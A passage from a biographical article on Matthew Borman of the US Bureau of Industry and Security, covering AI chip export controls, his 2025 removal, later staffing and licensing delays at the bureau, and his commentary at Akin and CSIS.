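The best record of how Borman presented the chip rules is a short set of slides dated 9 August 2023. In them, he said the rules aimed to "restrict items needed for leading edge AI model training and supercomputing", along with those needed for the most advanced processors and memory. Most of the rest is a guide to which entry or section of the EAR covers what. He reported that BIS had received 43 relevant comments raising about 50 issues, and that it was "drafting rule to respond to comments with revisions as warranted". Ten weeks later,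 the revised rule required a licence to sell the A800 to China. The slides contain no sign of the dispute inside the government, which was probably under way by then.

### Too lenient for Congress, too strict for Nvidia

In December 2023, the Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a review of BIS that drew heavily on Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official. The staff accused BIS of being too willing to license technology for China. They thought it too often put the commercial interests of individual companies before national security, and blamed this partly on its place in a department meant to increase exports.

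The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter summarised the review in *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. The staff described BIS as "reactive" and criticised it for issuing no controls on "foundational" technologies, although ECRA required it to identify them. They wanted the Operating Committee, where the Commerce chair normally decides alone, to settle disputed licences by majority vote. They also wanted BIS to apply a presumption of denial to all exports to China that it controlled for national security reasons. BIS also uses private letters to tell companies that a product needs a licence, like the notice Nvidia received in August 2022. The staff reported a concern that BIS sent these letters to prevent stronger action by other departments.

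Kendler spoke for BIS at a hearing on 12 December. BIS and the other departments had reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022, and had denied or returned about 26% of them. China cases took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 for other countries. She argued that these figures understated how strict the system was, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. Applications for China had fallen by 26% in a year. BIS had more than 700 Chinese parties on the Entity List, over 300 of them added under Biden.

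This reasonably answers the charge that BIS approved nearly everything, but it doesn't show that the approvals were safe, which would require examining what BIS approved and where the goods went. On the neglected technologies, Kendler said BIS had identified 46 for control under the relevant section of ECRA. The committee may still have been right, because that section covers "emerging" technologies as well as foundational ones and Kendler's total didn't separate them.

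Her evidence that the chip controls were working was weaker. She pointed out that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had removed its 14-nanometre process from the services listed on its website, but by then Huawei was already selling a phone with a more advanced, 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. She had a better example in China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The company had made no major advance beyond 90 nanometres. After leaving office, Borman also judged that the controls had slowed China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025).

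Nvidia had the opposite complaint. When BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". The company later said that commercial chips were no more of a security threat than airliners or pickup trucks. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although its sales there almost tripled. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia had "wanted no line to be drawn", and that it might have had more influence over where the line went if it had accepted that there would be one.

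Both complaints were about BIS and the administration's policy. The published summary of the House review doesn't name Borman, and neither does Finkle's statement as The Wire China quotes it.

### What became of the rules

The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, before BIS had enforced any of it. The older limits on chips for China stayed in place, but the administration began to use controls in trade negotiations. That month it restricted exports of chip design software after China held back rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July when China agreed to resume some sales. People familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the administration had drafted the software controls without BIS staff. The administration also banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the Biden rules had allowed, then reversed the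 ban in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds.

In January 2026, BIS went further and began to consider sales to China of the much stronger H200 case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires an applicant to show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2023 measure, more than three times the limit that brought the A800 under the controls. Estevez said he would not have allowed the H200 sales.

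Estevez also considered remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country without importing them, a bigger risk than smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

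The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they report to BIS.

It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The government had thus abolished Biden's worldwide system but taken up one of its main concerns, the remote use of chips. On 29 November, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would tighten its controls further if restricted chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

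## Removal from office in 2025 and work since

Borman lost his job in the second month of Trump's second term. Alper and Freifeld of Reuters first reported, citing three unnamed people, that the administration had asked him to resign. In a later version, which Air Freight News carried, Reuters reported that the administration had forced him out. The two accounts are compatible, since resigning on request isn't really voluntary. The same three people said that Eileen Albanese, who ran the office that licensed semiconductors, had also left, and two of them said the administration had forced her out too.

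The news was public by 25 February 2025, when The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025) cited the Reuters report. Borman's last day at work is less certain. In early March, Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* included him among at least three senior career officials who had left or planned to leave soon. The publication added that it was unclear whether BIS had fired anyone.

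Neither Borman nor the Commerce Department appears to have given a reason for his removal. The department did not respond to Reuters, which could not reach Borman, and Akin's announcement of his hiring did not mention how he had left. Reuters linked his removal to the administration's effort to shrink the government and push out career officials, whom the administration often accused, without evidence, of trying to subvert its agenda. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought Commerce was "a victim, not a target" of the general disorder.

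BIS had already put many new licence applications on hold in early February while it reviewed export control policy. James Rockas, the acting under secretary, led the review. He had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for overhauling the federal government. A former official complained to senators that staff were printing out applications on which the departments had already agreed, so that Rockas could decide them personally. Rockas lost the acting post in late February, around the time Borman's departure became public. Nothing in the press reports connects the two events or shows what Borman thought of the review.

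Former colleagues were dismayed. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the bureau, called Borman "the heart of BIS", and Bill Reinsch, another, said "He holds the place together". Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary, praised both Borman and Albanese. All three knew the work well, but Wolf was a lawyer at Akin and Reinsch an adviser at CSIS, and Borman had joined both organisations by mid-June.

### Fewer staff and slower licences

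Many others left after him. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported nearly 20% turnover among the staff who wrote rules and handled licences, in an article that Transport Topics also ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Bloomberg's reporters compared the 218 Export Administration employees in a 2024 budget request with LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website. Government personnel data showed that BIS as a whole had shrunk by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024. Unlike the turnover figure, that decline is net of new hires.

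Senator Elizabeth Warren also used a figure of roughly 20% in a July letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, but her figure is for the whole Commerce Department, not BIS alone.

Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025. At least 13 officials at director level or above left the bureau, nine of whom had worked there for a decade or more. At least 15 licensing officers also left. The International Policy Office, which Borman had overseen, had no staff.

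BIS also took longer to process licence applications, averaging 38 days in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Warren and the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) both used this comparison as evidence of decline, but they left out 2024. The average that year was already 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, so almost all of the increase would have come while Borman was still in office.

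The figure for 2024 is plausible, though it suits the bureau's current leaders and Warren was still asking for that year's annual report in July 2026. Two industry officials told Export Compliance Daily that BIS had been short of licensing officers even before the departures, and that the Biden administration's chip rules had worsened the shortage by generating more applications. The bureau's budget had also not increased in nearly a decade, according to Export Compliance Manager (2025).

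The average probably understates the delays in 2025, though, because BIS calculated it from the roughly 30,500 applications it processed, so an application that had waited a year without a decision wouldn't count. One US official told Reuters that summer that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, according to Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

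Companies reported much longer waits. In early 2026, 56% of respondents to a survey in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* said they waited more than 180 days on average, twice the 90-day limit. More than half said they had lost business because of delays. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, two thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and trade associations that want faster licensing had distributed the survey. The figures are a poor guide to the average exporter, but they show that some large companies were waiting far longer than 62 days.

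Staff losses probably contributed to the delays, but BIS had also changed how it decided applications. The first hold came before the news of Borman's removal. Jeffrey Kessler, who became under secretary in March 2025, then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, several people told Bloomberg. His predecessors had rarely intervened in individual applications. Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the only reliable way to get a decision was for a senior executive to meet Kessler in person.

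White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the closer scrutiny, saying the government had stopped "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions that affected national security. BIS reported that it had granted only 16 new licences involving companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden. That is a fall from about 500 a year to an annual rate of about 20. Some of the slowdown may therefore be deliberate.

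An unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that tighter control had not caused a backlog. The person attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications, and said many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs. That can hardly describe Borman's dealings with Kessler, because Reuters had reported Borman's removal before Kessler took over.

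Kessler also wanted less contact with industry. "I'm not trying to grow communication externally with exporters," he said in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025). BIS still answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase is some evidence against the charge that BIS stopped talking to companies, although exporters may have called more often because they were confused.

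Enforcement fared better. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. A few large cases can change such totals, and a settlement with Cadence, a chip design software company, accounted for $95 million.

In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) advised exporters that officials less attached to the old system might be open to simpler rules. They also noted that the new rules, though simpler, could cover far more transactions.

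### A law firm and a think tank

Akin announced on 6 May 2025 that it had hired Borman as senior counsel and Albanese as senior regulatory adviser. They joined several other former officials, including Wolf and a former BIS chief counsel. The American Conference Institute has described Borman as a partner, but Akin's own title for him is more reliable.

Akin says only that he helps clients around the world with US export controls. In this kind of practice, a lawyer for the Texan company would check how it had classified its gravity meter, look into the buyer, draft the licence application and answer the departments' questions. If the company had already shipped the meter without a licence, the lawyer might help it report the violation and negotiate a settlement. Clients also pay such lawyers for an informed guess about what officials will do next.

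A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, limits how former officials can represent others before the government. They may never do so in a specific case, such as a licence application, that they worked on personally and substantially while in office. For two years after leaving, they also can't do so in specific cases that were pending under their responsibility during their last year in office, even if they took no part in them. Former senior officials are also barred for one year from trying to influence their old agency on anyone else's behalf.

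The one-year ban almost certainly applied to Borman, given his rank, and would have ended around February 2026. The two-year ban should last until about February 2027. These bans mainly restrict contact with the government, so he could advise clients privately from the start. They also generally apply differently to regulations than to specific cases, so after the first year he could probably lobby BIS about a rule he had helped write. As a member of the District of Columbia bar, he is also subject to professional rules that prohibit lawyers from working, even behind the scenes, on cases they handled substantially in government.

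Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. The survey doesn't identify the law firms, so it isn't evidence about Akin or Borman. But it shows why companies might value a former official, and why smaller exporters might resent the practice.

At CSIS, Borman is a non-resident senior technical expert, a part-time role in the department that studies economic security and technology. CSIS's biography of him doesn't mention his work at Akin, which readers of his commentary would want to know about. His financial interests could bias him either way, because exporters usually want fewer controls and faster licences, but complicated controls bring work to trade lawyers. A more obvious reason for caution is that he helped carry out the policies he is judging when he says the controls on chips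 or on Russia have worked.

*Mattew Borman*, a University of Maryland speaker page that was online in April 2026, lists both posts. No later confirmation has been found, nor any sign that he has left either post. In January 2026 he spoke about Canadian enforcement at an export compliance conference in Canada. Most of his known public comments date from the summer of 2025.

### What he has said about export controls

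In a June 2025 podcast covered by Export Compliance Daily, Borman discussed export controls with Navin Girishankar, who heads his department at CSIS. He described controls as a tool within a broader plan, not a strategy in themselves. He said the difficulty was focusing on technology that matters and that the United States can control, because otherwise buyers go to foreign suppliers.

He thought the chip controls had partly worked, because China had obtained "some things that they shouldn't have" but hadn't made them in its own factories. The distinction matters because a factory can keep producing chips after a smuggled supply runs out. But his claim depends on what counts as "most advanced". The controls may have kept China from making chips at the frontier, but SMIC's 7-nanometre chips had already passed the threshold in the 2022 rule.

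Borman also questioned how far the chip controls should go. They seemed intended to stop China from training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but he wondered whether other uses of AI also threatened national security. Covering those uses would mean restricting more chips, and American companies would then need enough customers outside China.

Until George W. Bush's second term, he said, BIS had little expertise in what exporters shipped after it granted a licence. That mattered because companies use only about half of their approved licences. His most practical suggestion was that BIS now needed data on what was leaving third countries and where it was going. If a server goes legally from California to Malaysia, for example, American export records may not show that someone later sent it to China.

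Companies often object that losing Chinese sales leaves them less money for research, and that controls encourage China to develop its own technology. Borman saw "validity to both perspectives". He said that imposing controls was fairly easy, but that anticipating the consequences, including retaliation, was much harder.

The following month, he responded to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with a list of questions in *Experts React* (Girishankar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The plan promoted exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software. Borman asked whether BIS would process chip licences while officials were considering companies' proposals, and whether an approved package would still need a licence. He also asked whether chips could report their location without losing performance or security, and whether Commerce had the resources to monitor them. His other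 questions were whether Commerce had identified the uncontrolled foreign components in Chinese chipmaking equipment, and whether talks with allies about matching controls had resumed.

BIS later gave partial answers to the last two. In its annual report, it acknowledged gaps between American and allied controls, particularly on chipmaking equipment and components. The bureau said it was working with those allies, and that trade agreements now required several governments to align their controls with Washington's. Reinsch described a retreat from earlier cooperation, when officials travelled to compare notes and attended Wassenaar Arrangement meetings.

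### The debate with Marco Macchiavelli

In August 2025, CSIS published a written debate in *Back & Forth 5* (Macchiavelli, Girishankar and Borman, 2025). Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued that export controls were a "self-inflicted wound". Girishankar and Borman replied jointly, so it isn't clear which arguments were Borman's own.

Macchiavelli cited research showing that American suppliers lost revenue, profits and market value after the government restricted their Chinese customers, and that they couldn't easily find new customers. Girishankar and Borman accepted this but thought American companies' position relative to their competitors mattered more. They argued that the greater danger was that foreign suppliers would fill the gap. China would then catch up faster and eventually sell products that displaced American ones, including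 in the United States.

The two men recognised that this answer works only if other supplier countries impose similar controls. So far, those countries have done so only in part. BIS has admitted the gap on chipmaking equipment. In the CSIS survey, 43% of respondents said their foreign competitors faced no comparable controls, while 39% said they did.

Macchiavelli raised the problem of evasion through front companies and smuggled chips. Girishankar and Borman replied that Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips and moving them through complicated routes, which caused delay and disruption. The high price suggests that controls make chips harder to get, but it doesn't measure how many get through. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro,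 using intermediaries in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, a smuggling network could operate on a very large scale despite the extra cost. Former Commerce officials have since alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

Macchiavelli also worried that controls were pushing China to replace American technology sooner. He conceded that there was little or no data on the size of this effect, but pointed to Huawei's 2023 phone and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had performed well with comparatively little computing power. Girishankar and Borman answered that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would have advanced faster without them. They believed the controls had given the United States time, which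 would be valuable only if the country used it to invest and innovate.

Neither side could prove its case, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. China's earlier industrial plans show that it already wanted its own chip industry, but not whether American restrictions made it spend more or move faster.

The reply went further on Russia than Borman's cautious remarks in 2024. He and Girishankar wrote that controls had eroded Russia's ability to make precision missiles by raising costs and forcing it to use inferior parts. They offered no production figures and acknowledged that Russia was still getting chips from China and elsewhere.

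Girishankar and Borman ended by objecting to the use of export controls as bargaining tools. They argued that the Trump administration's recent deals over rare earths and chip revenue made the controls look "transactional rather than principled". Borman had been milder in June, when he warned that including controls in trade talks could weaken them.

That warning soon looked justified. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List and certain other government lists. One data company counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities. Days later, China announced broad limits on American access to rare earth magnets, citing the rule as one reason. BIS then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Washington and Beijing have since extended the truce to 10 January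 2027, and the suspension is to continue with it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export controls*. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China for a 25% fee, JD Supra reported.

The administration can reply that, in return for these concessions, the truce eased the dispute over rare earths. It has also used trade agreements to get other governments to align their controls, so negotiation can strengthen controls as well as weaken them. In November 2026, with the truce still in force, BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
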